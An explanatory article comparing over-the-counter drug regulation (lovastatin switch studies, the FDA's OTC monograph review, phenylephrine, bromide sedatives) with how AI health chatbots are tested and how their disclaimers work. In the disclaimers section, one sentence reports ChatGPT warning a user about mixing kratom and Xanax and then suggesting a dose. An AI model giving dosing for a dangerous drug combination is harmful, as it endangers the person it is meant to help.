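Merck's attempts to sell the cholesterol drug lovastatin (Mevacor) over the counter show how much results can differ across the three tests. More than 90% of participants understood what the drug treated and how often to take it, and about 90% understood the warnings on pregnancy and liver disease. But to decide whether the drug was suitable, a buyer had to combine these facts with others about age, cholesterol level, heart risk and current medicines. In one actual-use study, FDA reviewers found that three of the 209 people who believed they could start the drug immediately were right on every condition.

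The FDA's advisers rejected over-the-counter sale of lovastatin at 10 mg in 2000 because they doubted its safety and effectiveness. In 2005 Merck proposed a 20 mg dose for men 45 and over and women 55 and over with moderately high cholesterol and two other risk factors for heart disease. The company had run an actual-use study of 3,316 people in shopping malls. Mechcatie, in *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin’s OTC Switch*, reports that a third of those who used the drug didn't know their level of LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, at the first visit. About 43% had fewer than two risk factors, and 55% had a condition or took a medicine that the label warned about. Many of those who chose correctly had relied on a doctor's advice.

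The advisers voted 20 to 3 against OTC sale, although nearly all of them considered the drug safe enough for it. Several said they would have voted for it if pharmacists had to question buyers first, as British pharmacists already did with another Merck statin.

Merck rewrote the label, added a decision tree and tried again in December 2007 with a study called SELECT. More than 1,400 people looked at the package in a mock shop, where they could question a pharmacist, and decided whether the drug was right for them. *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* (Mechcatie, 2008) gives the results for the 662 people whose label used LDL levels. Of these, 71.5% chose correctly, 439 by deciding against the drug and 34 by deciding that it was right for them.

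That sounds respectable. But Drug Store News' *fda panel votes keep mevacor statin prescription only* reports that only 16% of those who chose the drug were right to do so, compared with 98% of those who turned it down. These percentages make it possible to estimate the missing numbers:

| Participant's decision | Drug was suitable | Drug was not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it | 34 | About 180 |
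| Turned it down | About 10 | 439 |

Only about 44 of the 662 participants were suitable for the drug. Judging everyone unsuitable would have been right about 93% of the time, much more often than the participants were when they used the label.

The 16% makes the label look a little worse than it was, though. About three quarters of the suitable people chose the drug, and so did 29% of the unsuitable ones. Because the unsuitable group was 14 times as large, its mistakes outnumbered the correct choices. If half the participants had been suitable and each group had behaved the same way, about 73% of those choosing the drug would have been right. A result like this depends heavily on who takes part, and a company's advertising would affect who picks up the box in a real shop.

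The mistaken buyers were also a mixed group. A quarter of those who wanted the pill had too little heart risk to qualify, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA advisers nix OTC bid* (2007). The advocacy group Public Citizen, which criticized the plan, noted that 29% of the women who considered themselves suitable were under 55. Some of them could have become pregnant while taking a drug that might harm a fetus. More than 30% of participants already on a cholesterol medicine thought lovastatin suited them too. Drug Store News reports that 55% of those would have swapped their current treatment for it.

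The panel voted 10 to 2 against approval, with one abstention. One of the two supporters, the cardiologist Thomas Pickering, argued that statins are extremely safe and that many people who need one don't take it. The study couldn't settle this serious argument because it counted wrong choices without weighing their consequences. It treated a low-risk buyer who wastes about a dollar a day the same as a high-risk patient who gives up a stronger prescription. KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication* reports that FDA reviewers found the drug reasonably safe and effective for people at moderate risk who used it properly, but were not convinced that buyers would understand the label well enough to do that.

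Software has since done better at this job. In a trial of another statin, rosuvastatin, which Steven Nissen and colleagues reported in 2024, people entered their details into a web app that worked out whether they qualified. About 91% of 1,196 participants got the right initial result. AstraZeneca, which makes the drug, paid for the trial, and the participants differed from Merck's, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But the app combined several facts about each person, the step at which label readers had gone wrong.

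### AI disclaimers

A chatbot can also ask about a person's circumstances and combine the answers. For some years, though, the usual warning on AI health advice was much cruder than a Drug Facts label. The chatbot said in one sentence that it was an AI and could not give medical advice.

Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) found that the share of answers containing such sentences fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. They put 500 medical questions to successive generations of models and searched the answers for disclaimers. They also gave models 1,500 medical images, including chest X-rays and mammograms. The share of answers about images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

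The decline is real, but it covers only one kind of warning. The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer acknowledged that the AI wasn't qualified to give medical advice. They didn't count suggestions to see a doctor, so a model with a score of zero might still have sent many users to one. A search of the answers would also miss notices that companies put elsewhere, such as the line below ChatGPT's text box warning that it can make mistakes. Even in 2022, nearly three quarters of answers had no disclaimer.

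How much users lost depends on whether disclaimers affect what people do. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people the same medical advice and varied only the stated author. People considered the advice less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed an AI had been involved. Participants judged someone else's problem and said what they would do, so they might behave differently when ill themselves.

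If a standing disclaimer works this way, it makes people trust all the advice a little less, including the correct advice to go to hospital. Because the same sentence appears under every answer, it can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Regular users probably also stop noticing it, much as buyers skip the warnings on a familiar brand of painkiller.

Research on drug labels favours more specific warnings. In a test of several warnings about mixing acetaminophen with alcohol, people best remembered the one in red that explicitly described the danger. In another experiment, an icon marking products that contain acetaminophen reduced the number of people who took two of them together, and it helped people with limited literacy most. Catlin and Brass caution that these were simulations, and that drawing attention to one warning may draw it away from the others. A printed label has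 to carry every warning for every buyer, so each added warning makes the others harder to find.

Unlike a printed label, a chatbot can tailor its warnings to what a user has told it. Suppose a woman with flu has mentioned the cold remedy she is taking and asks what else would help her headache. A specific warning that the remedy already contains acetaminophen, so she shouldn't also take Tylenol, would be far more useful than a standing disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. She could also check the warning against the box. But it works only if she mentions the remedy and the chatbot gets the ingredient right, and a user who receives one precise warning may assume there are no other risks.

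A specific warning can also fail because of what comes after it. ChatGPT warned Sam Nelson about combining kratom and Xanax, then suggested a dose. Tests of chatbot warnings therefore need to cover the whole answer, and preferably what the user does next.

### What happens when people use the chatbot

Most tests of AI health advice leave out the user. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), for example, physicians graded 888 chatbot answers and found 5% to 13% of them unsafe, depending on the model. Like laboratory analysis of a drug, such tests are necessary but can't show what people will do with the product at home.

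Andrew Bean and colleagues tested language models with members of the public in a randomised study released in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant read a scenario, imagined being the patient, and looked for help. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine. Participants then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

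| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task.

In the conversations, many users described the symptoms incompletely, so the models had less information than the researchers had given them. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more. Many users therefore had a correct answer on the screen and didn't choose it, often because it was listed with other possibilities. Users who left out symptoms resemble the lovastatin buyers who didn't know their cholesterol level, while those who passed over a correct answer resemble the buyers who understood each line of the label but couldn't apply it to themselves.

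The researchers also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, played by another language model. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their results did not predict where the people would fail. This is a problem for any company that hopes to save money by testing on simulated users.

There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to today's chatbots. The models date from 2024, and newer ones know more medicine and may be better at asking for missing details. A person with a real headache also knows more about it than a participant who has just read a description of one, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right. Part of the poor result on the level of care came from the models themselves, which were right only 56.3% of the time even when given all the facts. Better models should raise that figure, but whether they also close the gap between the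 model and its user depends on how they conduct the conversation.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers built a version of Gemini that asks about the user's situation before it gives a full answer. They had 130 people bring their own health questions to it and to ordinary Gemini. Participants found the version that asked questions more helpful and better suited to their concerns. This supports asking about the user's situation first, and the study used real complaints, which Bean and colleagues did not. But it measured what people liked, as the FDA did when it asked shoppers to rank labels, so it can't establish whether anyone made a better decision.

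### An actual-use study for a chatbot

An actual-use study would combine the strengths of these experiments by following people with real complaints and checking what they did. Researchers could recruit adults with a new health problem through pharmacies and the phone lines of clinics, and send anyone with an obvious emergency straight to care. They would then randomly assign the rest to one of three arms:

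1. The person's usual sources of information, without a chatbot.
2. The chatbot as the company offers it, with its standing notice.
3. The same chatbot, changed so that it asks about age, pregnancy, illnesses and medicines before it gives advice, then puts the most important warning for that person next to the advice.

Comparing the first two arms would show whether the chatbot helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the questions and warnings help. The first arm would still have some exposure to AI, because search engines now show AI summaries. Researchers could record who read a summary instead of trying to forbid it.

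This study would be harder to design than a drug study because researchers would have to step in if a participant decided to sleep off what may be a stroke. Each participant would therefore record a plan before speaking to anyone on the team, and a nurse would read the plans immediately and phone anyone who might be in danger. A dangerous plan would still count as a failure even if the nurse prevented the harm. Doctors who didn't know which arm each participant was in would then interview the participants and judge how urgently each one needed care.

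The outcomes would follow the same four tasks as treating oneself with an OTC drug:

| Task | What the researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | Whether the planned care was as urgent as the doctors thought necessary |
| Choosing a treatment | Whether the person took anything unsafe for them |
| Using it correctly | Doses above the maximum, or two products with the same ingredient |
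| Knowing when to stop | Whether the person got help when symptoms persisted or became worse |

The main outcome should be under-triage, here meaning the person planned less urgent care than they needed. Researchers should report unnecessary visits separately, because a single figure for correct decisions would hide which kind of error people made, as the 71.5% did for lovastatin. Most participants would have minor complaints, so a chatbot that told everybody to stay at home would score very well on such a figure. Researchers should also set the acceptable rate of each error before they see any results.

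The number of participants depends on how large a difference the study needs to detect. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the size of each arm:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of under-triage in the two arms. The value of a limits the risk of a false alarm, and b sets the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that 12% of people under-react with the ordinary chatbot and that the questions and warnings would reduce this to 8%. A small pilot study would have to check these rates. With two main comparisons, a is about 2.24 for an overall false-alarm risk of 5%, and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula gives about 1,060 people per arm. If 15% dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,250 per arm, or 3,750 across the three arms. That is slightly more than Merck recruited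 for its 2005 study.

A study of this size would still reveal little about rare emergencies. If one participant in a hundred had a hidden emergency, each arm would contain about a dozen emergencies, far too few to compare. To show that a chatbot had cut the share of emergencies missed from 20% to 10%, a study would need about 200 emergencies per arm, and so roughly 20,000 people in each. Written scenarios with human participants are the practical choice for studying these cases, although they are artificial.

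The other difficulty is that recruiting 3,750 people and following each for a month could easily take longer than the company keeps a model in service. If the company preserved the tested version until the study ended, the results would apply to a product that most customers no longer used. It would be better to keep the study open and, whenever a new model arrives, randomly assign new participants to the old model or the new one. Before each release, the company could also run the shorter scenario test on a few hundred people to catch a model that answers medical questions better but leaves users more confused.

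## How the OTC Drug Review judged products by category

Consumer studies and ordinary drug approvals each cover one product at a time. This was a problem for the FDA in the 1960s, because Congress had just required proof that medicines work and shops already sold a huge number of OTC products. The FDA decided to judge ingredients by category instead, an approach that might also suit AI health answers.

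### The efficacy requirement of 1962

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill sold in Europe for several years before doctors linked it to serious birth defects. The FDA had refused to clear it for American sale. The disaster concerned safety, but the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed in 1962, also dealt with effectiveness. They required the maker of a new drug to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its label claims.

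The requirement covered OTC drugs as well as prescription ones. Congress exempted drugs that were already on sale and had never needed an application, which included many OTC remedies. It did not exempt drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. In 1966 the FDA began using expert panels at the National Academy of Sciences to review these drugs, about 3,500 prescription and 500 OTC. Only 25% of the OTC drugs were found safe and effective for their intended uses, according to GAO's *FDA's Approach To Reviewing Over-The-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, But Progress Is Slow* (1982), an audit for Congress.

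Manufacturers challenged the review in court, and in 1973 the Supreme Court largely sided with the FDA. One ruling especially important for OTC drugs concerned the exemption from the approval process for drugs that experts generally recognised as safe and effective. The Court held that general recognition of effectiveness requires at least substantial evidence, so a seller could not rely on a drug's good reputation among doctors without proper studies to support it.

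### Too many products, far fewer ingredients

In 1972 the FDA estimated that at least 100,000 OTC products were on the market, and perhaps as many as 500,000. If the earlier review took six years to cover about 4,000 products, reviewing 100,000 at the same pace would have taken 150 years.

Suing manufacturers one by one would not have been any easier. According to Guo and colleagues, the FDA wanted to avoid arguing in court about which old products were exempt from the 1962 law. It also wanted to avoid making some companies change their products while competitors went on selling theirs with the same false claims. GAO points out that even if the FDA won, the company could slightly alter the drug and its label and sell it as a different one.

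The FDA believed that practically all OTC products contained some combination of about 200 active ingredients, so it planned to judge the ingredients instead of each product. The panels eventually reviewed more than 700 ingredients, which is still less than 1% of the lowest estimate of the number of products.

An ordinary FDA approval covers one specific product, including how the company makes it. Under the category system, nobody at the FDA evaluated the finished product before sale. In 2014 the FDA itself listed the lack of this check as a weakness of the system.

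### How an ingredient went through the review

The FDA adopted its procedure for the OTC Drug Review in May 1972. It had four steps:

1. The FDA searched the scientific literature, asked for further evidence, and gave everything to a panel of seven voting experts. Industry and consumers also had representatives, who could not vote. The panel sorted the ingredients and their uses into three categories and recommended wording for the labels.
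2. The FDA published the panel's report as a proposed monograph, a draft rule for that type of drug, and invited comments.
3. After considering the comments, the FDA published its own version, called a tentative final monograph. People could object again, and the FDA could allow them a hearing before the commissioner.
4. The FDA published the final monograph and set the date on which it took effect. Anyone who still disagreed could go to court.

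| Category | The panel's judgement | What it meant once the monograph was final |
|---|---|---|
| I | Generally recognised as safe and effective (GRASE), with truthful labelling | Companies could sell it under the monograph |
| II | Not generally recognised as safe and effective, or misbranded | Companies had to change the product, withdraw it or apply for approval |
| III | Too little evidence to decide | At first companies could keep selling it while they did more studies, but a court stopped this in 1979 |

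Manufacturers supplied most of the evidence, according to *FAQs About the OTC Review* by CHPA, the trade association for OTC medicines. This was hard to avoid, since few others had studied the products. Publishing the reports gave critics some chance to spot a one-sided selection of evidence.

CHPA compares a monograph to a recipe book. Each monograph set the permitted ingredients, doses, forms, uses and label wording, and any company that followed it could start selling without asking the FDA. Companies could choose their own brand names and inactive ingredients, as long as those ingredients were safe and didn't interfere with the drug. The FDA checked compliance afterwards, through inspections.

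### What counted as safe and effective

The FDA defined a drug as safe if harmful reactions were uncommon when the label gave adequate directions and warnings, and if the drug had a low potential for harm through abuse even when it was widely available.

To count as effective, a drug had to be reasonably expected to provide "clinically significant relief of the type claimed" in a significant proportion of the people it was meant for. The regulation did not specify how large that proportion had to be. A drug could qualify without helping everyone, but a tiny effect that only an instrument could detect would not be enough.

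The best proof was a controlled clinical study, though the FDA could waive this requirement where such studies were unnecessary or inappropriate. Panels were normally supposed to rely on published research, because experts can't generally recognise results they haven't seen. Unpublished studies and experience from years of sales could support the case, but sales experience alone couldn't prove that a drug worked. Panels were not to consider isolated case reports at all. These rules excluded letters from grateful customers, the kind of evidence that patent-medicine makers had used most.

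### What the panels found

The panels held 508 meetings and examined about 20,000 volumes of data. By the last report, in 1983, they had reviewed 722 active ingredients. Guo and colleagues report results of 30% in category I, 34% in category II and 36% in category III.

These percentages are probably shares of uses, not of ingredients. GAO counted 1,393 uses for 731 ingredients and got almost the same percentages (31%, 33% and 36%), which it explains are shares of uses. Aspirin, for example, appears four times, including once as a painkiller and once as a fever reducer. An ingredient could pass for one use and fail for another.

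Either way, fewer than a third passed, a poor result for medicines that people had been buying for years. The panels lacked enough evidence on more than half of those that didn't pass, so these weren't necessarily useless. The figures also count obscure and popular ingredients equally, so they don't measure what share of the medicines in people's cupboards was unproven.

Some benefits came quickly. Manufacturers recalled over 700 products containing methapyrilene, an antihistamine that possibly caused cancer. The FDA removed zirconium from aerosol antiperspirants because it could cause lung disease, and it ended the sale of daytime sedatives, including those made with bromides. Companies reformulated two leading painkillers and began labeling sunscreens with a number showing how much protection they gave.

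The review also made more drugs available without a prescription. The FDA had told the panels to consider whether any prescription ingredients would be safe to sell over the counter, and they recommended 37. By March 1982 the FDA had allowed 17 of these, including hydrocortisone, an anti-inflammatory for the skin. Some companies started selling former prescription drugs over the counter as soon as a panel seemed to favour them, without waiting for the FDA's decision. In 1976 the FDA had to set rules under which companies could do this at their own risk.

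### Antacids, finished in just over two years

The antacid panel first met in February 1972. It held five working meetings that year and reported in January 1973. The FDA published the proposed monograph in April, the tentative one in November, and the final one on June 4, 1974.

The panel accepted 28 active ingredients in 13 groups. Another nine had little or no effect on acid, or too little evidence. The panel also rejected several claims, including that an antacid could help with "nervous or emotional disturbance", heavy smoking or morning sickness. Simethicone, which people take for gas, is not an antacid, so the FDA wrote a separate monograph for it. The agency proposed giving companies six months to change their products, withdraw them or apply for approval.

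Antacids were an easy category to start with because a laboratory can measure how much acid a tablet neutralises, and the final monograph set a minimum. The antacid panel was also the first of the 17, so the FDA's staff had little other panel work to handle.

Enforcement went much less smoothly. The FDA began checking antacids against the monograph in 1976 but had no accurate list of the products on sale, so staff searched catalogues and visited manufacturers. This took about three years, and the FDA still didn't know if it had found every product. By January 1982, more than seven years after the final monograph, it hadn't finished its first look at the products it had found.

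### Antiseptics, unfinished after almost fifty

The FDA asked for evidence on antiseptics in January 1972, before the antacid panel met. The antiseptic panel reported in July 1974, and the FDA published the tentative final monograph in January 1978. The delay up to that point was not unusual.

Then companies and others sent in petitions and new data, and the FDA kept reopening the record. In 1991 it split off first-aid antiseptics and proposed to accept 18 ingredients for them. In 1994 it issued a new proposal for handwashes and for the products that hospitals use before surgery. For almost two decades after that, its only action on the active ingredients was to ask for more data in 2003.

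In 2010 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the FDA over the delay. It was particularly worried that triclosan and triclocarban, used in antibacterial soaps, could encourage bacteria to resist antibiotics. The FDA agreed to a court-supervised timetable in 2013. Three years later it ruled out 19 ingredients for consumer washes, including triclosan and triclocarban. A 2019 rule on hand rubs excluded 28 more but put off a decision on three, including alcohol. So when the COVID-19 pandemic began, the FDA still had no final monograph for alcohol hand gel.

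Antiseptics are harder to judge than antacids. A surgeon scrubbing before an operation and a family washing their hands at home might use the same chemical, but the benefit and the amount of exposure differ, and the original category covered both uses. The FDA eventually divided the category, though each new division required another round of proposals and comments. The difficulty of the science can explain some of the delay, but not why a lawsuit led to more decisions in six years than the FDA had made in the previous thirty.

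### Why the review took so long

The FDA expected to finish the review in 1977, but later moved the date to 1984 and then to 1990. GAO found that after ten years the agency had completed 4 of 64 planned regulations. According to Bodie, about 88 rulemakings were still open shortly before the 2020 reform.

One cause of the delay was the procedure. In 1972 it was unclear whether courts would treat FDA rules of this kind as binding law or just as the agency's opinion, so the FDA built in several rounds of comments and hearings to make the rules easier to defend. Courts soon settled the question in the FDA's favour, but the extra rounds remained. Congress and successive presidents then added requirements for federal rules in general, such as estimates of paperwork, effects on small businesses, and costs and benefits. Because each monograph was published in three stages, these requirements could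 delay it repeatedly.

The review was also short of money. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing prescription drugs, but the FDA couldn't spend those fees on OTC monographs, and the monograph budget stayed at $7 million to $8 million a year. In 2016 the FDA spent $1.16 billion on the drugs covered by the fees and $7.9 million on OTC monograph drugs. Fewer than thirty full-time staff oversaw the monograph drugs, and court orders, a special law on sunscreens and urgent safety problems took up nearly all of their time.

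The review was already far behind in 1982, even though its staff had grown from 6 to more than 40. The GAO blamed much of the delay on management. The FDA allowed 16 months for dealing with comments on a monograph, whether it had received 17 sets of comments or 917. One employee spent nearly three years on the comments about painkillers. Drafts piled up in the director's office, while the branches responsible for writing them had too little to do. The FDA named ten top priorities in 1978, and almost four years later seven of them had not moved to the next stage.

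Peter Barton Hutt, who was the FDA's chief counsel when the review began, took a similar view at a 2014 hearing. He said the agency had "all the money in the world" but had not given the right people the authority to finish. His claim about money is hard to believe, since the office had $8 million a year. But the early record suggests that more money alone would not have fixed the problem, and the FDA said that same year that its difficulties were partly systemic.

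The delay didn't hurt companies whose products were already on sale, because they could mostly keep selling them, but it was a problem for anyone with a new product. The review covered drugs that had been on the American market by 1972, and for three decades the FDA usually refused to count experience with a drug abroad. In 2002 the agency opened a route for foreign ingredients and predicted about thirty new products a year. By March 2020 it had accepted no ingredients that way.

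### The *Cutler* lawsuits

At the start of the review, the FDA announced that it would not act against OTC products still awaiting a decision, except in cases of fraud or serious danger to health. It also let companies keep selling category III ingredients even after the final monograph, while they gathered evidence.

A group of consumers sued, and in *Cutler v. Kennedy* (1979) a federal district court ruled that the FDA could not formally authorise the sale of drugs that nobody had shown to be safe and effective. The FDA withdrew the rule and moved the time for new studies earlier, giving companies twelve months after the tentative monograph to submit evidence. If an ingredient was still unproven when the monograph became final, companies had to remove it from their products.

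The ruling achieved less than it seemed to, because the FDA still left products alone before the final stage unless they might endanger health, and nearly all the monographs were years from that stage. According to GAO, the ruling also contributed to the delays, because the FDA could no longer finish a monograph and leave the doubtful ingredients for later. Companies with weak evidence now had even more reason to hope that their monograph stayed unfinished.

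Consumers sued again over the policy and the review's slow pace. In *Cutler v. Hayes* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the policy, reasoning that an agency with limited resources may put threats to life ahead of a rule meant mainly to stop people wasting money. But the court found that the review had moved "sluggishly at best" and told the lower court to examine whether the delay was unreasonable.

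The appeals court gave the best argument for leaving unproven products on sale. If the FDA forced a drug off the market and later evidence showed that it worked, the removal would have been pointless for the public and financially disastrous for the manufacturer. Customers who found the drug helpful would have gone without it in the meantime. Many of these drugs lacked good studies because nobody had required any when they came out, so the lack of studies was little indication of whether they worked.

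The consumers replied that buyers should not bear the burden of uncertainty. Congress had required evidence since 1962, and people were still paying for medicines that might be ineffective or unsafe. Someone who relies on a useless remedy may also put off getting one that works. And a company that can sell a drug without evidence has little reason to pay for a study that might show it doesn't work. The FDA acknowledged in 2014 that the system discouraged companies from doing studies.

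Both sides had a good case in 1972, when the FDA expected to finish in five years, but the case for patience became much weaker with each decade. GAO's *Nonprescription Drugs* (1992) found that companies had still not had to show that many OTC drugs were safe and effective before selling them to the public. A fixed deadline would have answered most of the objections by giving companies time to run their studies and a strong reason to start them. The twelve-month period had little force as a deadline until the FDA issued the final monograph.

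### The 2020 reform

By 2017 the FDA, the industry and many members of Congress agreed on the outline of a new system. The bill then stalled, partly because a senator held it up to put pressure on the FDA over flavoured e-cigarettes. Congress passed it in March 2020 as part of the CARES Act, the pandemic emergency law. Guo and colleagues draw on their own knowledge of the negotiations, so their account is well informed but not an outsider's view.

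The Act cleared most of the backlog at once by changing the legal status of the drugs:

| Status before the Act | Status after it |
|---|---|
| Category I in a final or tentative final monograph | Legally GRASE |
| Category III in a tentative final monograph, or category I in an earlier proposal | Allowed to stay on sale until the FDA decides |
| Category II in a tentative final monograph | Off the market after 180 days without an approved application |

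To benefit from either of the first two, a drug also had to follow its monograph and the general rules. The Act therefore completed much of the review by statute. This was reasonable for ingredients that the FDA had provisionally accepted and people had used for decades. But it provided no evidence for the unproven ingredients, which can still be sold with no deadline for a decision. For sunscreens, Congress largely went back to a 1999 rule and set aside a 2019 FDA proposal.

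The FDA now changes a monograph by administrative order, which avoids many of the requirements for making federal rules. It publishes a proposed order, usually allows at least 45 days for comments, and then issues a final order. Companies can appeal within the FDA, ask for a hearing and go to court, and the order normally doesn't take effect until they have had the chance to do so. In an emergency, or to add a safety warning, the FDA can put an order into effect before hearing objections.

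Manufacturers pay annual fees to fund this work. They can also ask the FDA to add an ingredient or make another change. A request costs $587,529 in the 2026 financial year, or $117,505 if it is minor, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Hikes Fees for OTC Drug Requests* (2025). In return, the company can get 18 months during which competitors cannot sell the same product under the monograph. Guo and colleagues doubted that this would attract many companies, since an ordinary approval can bring three or five years of protection.

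The first new ingredient to come through the system was bemotrizinol, a sunscreen filter. In September 2024, DSM Nutritional Products asked the FDA to add it to the sunscreen monograph. The FDA issued a proposed order in December 2025, its first in response to a company's request, according to Covington's *FDA Proposes Groundbreaking Amendment to OTC Sunscreen Monograph* (2025). The final order of June 10, 2026 made bemotrizinol the monograph's first new active ingredient since the late 1990s, according to Venable's *FDA Clears the Way for Bemotrizinol* (2026).

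The whole process took about twenty and a half months, three months longer than the target FDA and industry had agreed for such requests. That is still much better than the old route for foreign ingredients, which never produced an approval. But one new ingredient in six years is a low number so far, even allowing for the time FDA needed to hire staff. FDA reports that it met most of its goals for 2024 and 2025, which mainly measure whether it keeps to its timetable. According to FDA's *Final Administrative Order* on bemotrizinol, a broader update of the sunscreen rules was still only a proposal when the ingredient was approved.

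### Phenylephrine

The reform has been slower to remove a drug that doesn't work. Phenylephrine is the decongestant that replaced pseudoephedrine on open shelves after pseudoephedrine moved behind the counter. The review finished evaluating phenylephrine, and the drug passed every step. Bishop's presentation to the FDA's advisers, *Background and Regulatory History of Oral Phenylephrine*, traces it from a panel report published in 1976 through a tentative monograph in 1985 to a final one in 1994.

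The panel had relied on older studies, many of which measured how easily air passed through the nose. In later, larger trials, people reported how congested they felt, and those who swallowed phenylephrine did no better than those on a placebo, even at up to four times the usual dose. A plausible explanation is that the gut and liver break down most of a swallowed dose before it reaches the blood vessels in the nose. Nasal sprays avoid this problem, and the FDA's proposal doesn't affect them.

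In September 2023 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously that the evidence did not support the standard dose of oral phenylephrine. They also saw no good case for a higher dose, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph*. Patient Care (2024) reports that the FDA then reviewed all the available data, including the studies that had supported the drug thirty years earlier. The agency reached the same conclusion and proposed in November 2024 to remove the drug from the monograph.

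CHPA (2024) objected that the proposal contradicted earlier FDA decisions and committee advice, and that people should be free to choose the products they prefer. The first point is true, but it doesn't help CHPA's case much if the earlier decisions relied on weaker studies. The argument about choice would be stronger if buyers could read on the box that the decongestant probably doesn't work, but they currently choose it because it is labeled as effective.

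The case shows that when the FDA judges by category, a mistake about one ingredient affects every product that contains it. The mistake can also spread. In 2006 the FDA added a second form of the drug, phenylephrine bitartrate, and FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order OTC000036* explains that it did so only on evidence that the body absorbs this form much like the first. The 2020 Act then turned the existing monograph into an order without anyone reviewing the ingredient again. But a single new order can correct the mistake for all of these products.

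The FDA hasn't done so yet. The fast procedure is for urgent dangers and safety warnings, and the agency has found very few serious side effects in people who take phenylephrine as directed, so it has to use the ordinary procedure. It accepted comments until May 2025. In late July 2026, FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* still described the removal as a proposal and said that sales could continue. A final order would take effect a year after publication, to give companies time to reformulate, so shops will probably be able to sell the drug until at least the second half of 2027, almost four years after the advisers' vote.

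## How bromide sedatives were removed from sale

Bromides went through the same review as phenylephrine, but they could put people in a psychiatric ward, a more serious harm than the money phenylephrine wastes. Americans took these salts of the element bromine for about a century to calm their nerves, cure headaches and get to sleep.

### A sedative found by mistake

In the mid-1850s the London doctor Charles Locock gave potassium bromide to patients with epilepsy because he wrongly believed that masturbation caused their fits, and he knew that bromides reduced sex drive. According to *Bromides*, Ban's short history of the drug, the treatment controlled the seizures anyway and drew doctors' attention to bromide's sedative effect.

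Companies soon sold bromides directly to the public. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) dates Miles Nervine, a remedy for "nerves", to 1884, and Bromo-Seltzer, which people took for headaches and hangovers, to 1888. These products were so familiar that "bromide" became a word for a soothing cliché.

The FDA summarised the later history in a 1978 proposal, which Forbes (1979) reprinted for a Senate committee in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*. By the late 1920s doctors prescribed bromides widely and shops sold them freely. Barbiturates and then the tranquillisers of the 1950s largely replaced them on prescription. By the 1970s OTC products were the largest remaining source of bromide in medicine, so most people still taking it had no doctor monitoring them.

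### How a daily dose builds up

Bromide is chemically very similar to the chloride in table salt, and the body treats the two almost alike. Bromide passes into the blood within hours and spreads through the fluid outside the cells, about 15 litres in a 70 kg man. There it replaces some of the chloride and depresses the nervous system. The kidneys filter both substances out of the blood but return most of each, and they return slightly more of the bromide. Half of a dose therefore takes about 12 days to leave the body.

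If half remains after 12 days, about 94.4% remains after one day. Someone who takes the same dose D every day will therefore have this much in the body just after the nth dose:

D × (1 − 0.944ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.944)

| Days of use | Bromide in the body, in daily doses | Share of the final level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 7 | 5.9 | 33% |
| 12 | 8.9 | 50% |
| 24 | 13.4 | 75% |
| 36 | 15.6 | 88% |
| 90 | 17.7 | 99% |

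The amount of bromide in the body stops rising when the 5.6% lost each day equals the daily dose. The body then holds roughly 17 daily doses on average, varying from about 16.8 just before a dose to 17.8 just after. Someone who takes bromide every day for three months almost reaches that level.

Experiments on volunteers show that this calculation is roughly right but can be too high by about a factor of two. IPCS INCHEM's *Bromide Ion*, a 1988 toxicology review, describes 20 people who took 1 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight daily for eight weeks. The calculation predicts about 85 mg per litre of blood plasma, including the small amount already present. The men averaged about 66 and the women about 78. At nine times the dose, the calculation predicts roughly 740, while the averages in two trials ranged from about 340 to 640.

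The slow build-up made bromides a poor treatment for an occasional bad night. A single dose does nothing, because the drug starts to work at about 500 mg per litre. The FDA calculated that 1 g three times a day would take a week to reach that level, and by then the sedation lasts day and night. After three weeks at the same dose, the level would be about 1,100 mg per litre, at which the FDA expected rashes, dizziness, irritability and trouble with thinking and memory.

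Doctors usually diagnosed bromide poisoning (bromism) at blood bromide levels of 1,500 mg per litre or more, but some patients became ill at 500 and others tolerated more than 1,500. The lowest effective level was therefore high enough to poison some people. Severe cases caused hallucinations, stupor or coma. Bromide also crosses the placenta. One nurse drank a quart of an over-the-counter bromide product the day before she gave birth, and a week later her baby was in hospital, lethargic and feeding poorly. The mother and baby both recovered.

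The same dose could also become dangerous if the patient's diet or health changed. Packer, the psychiatrist who wrote the *Psychiatric Times* article, helped treat an older man with diabetes who was drinking six or seven bottles of Bromo-Seltzer a day, presumably before the maker removed the bromide. His damaged kidneys cleared bromide slowly. He attacked an intern he believed was organising an alien invasion. The doctors considered pneumonia, a urinary infection and low blood sugar before his wife took a bottle of Bromo-Seltzer out of her purse.

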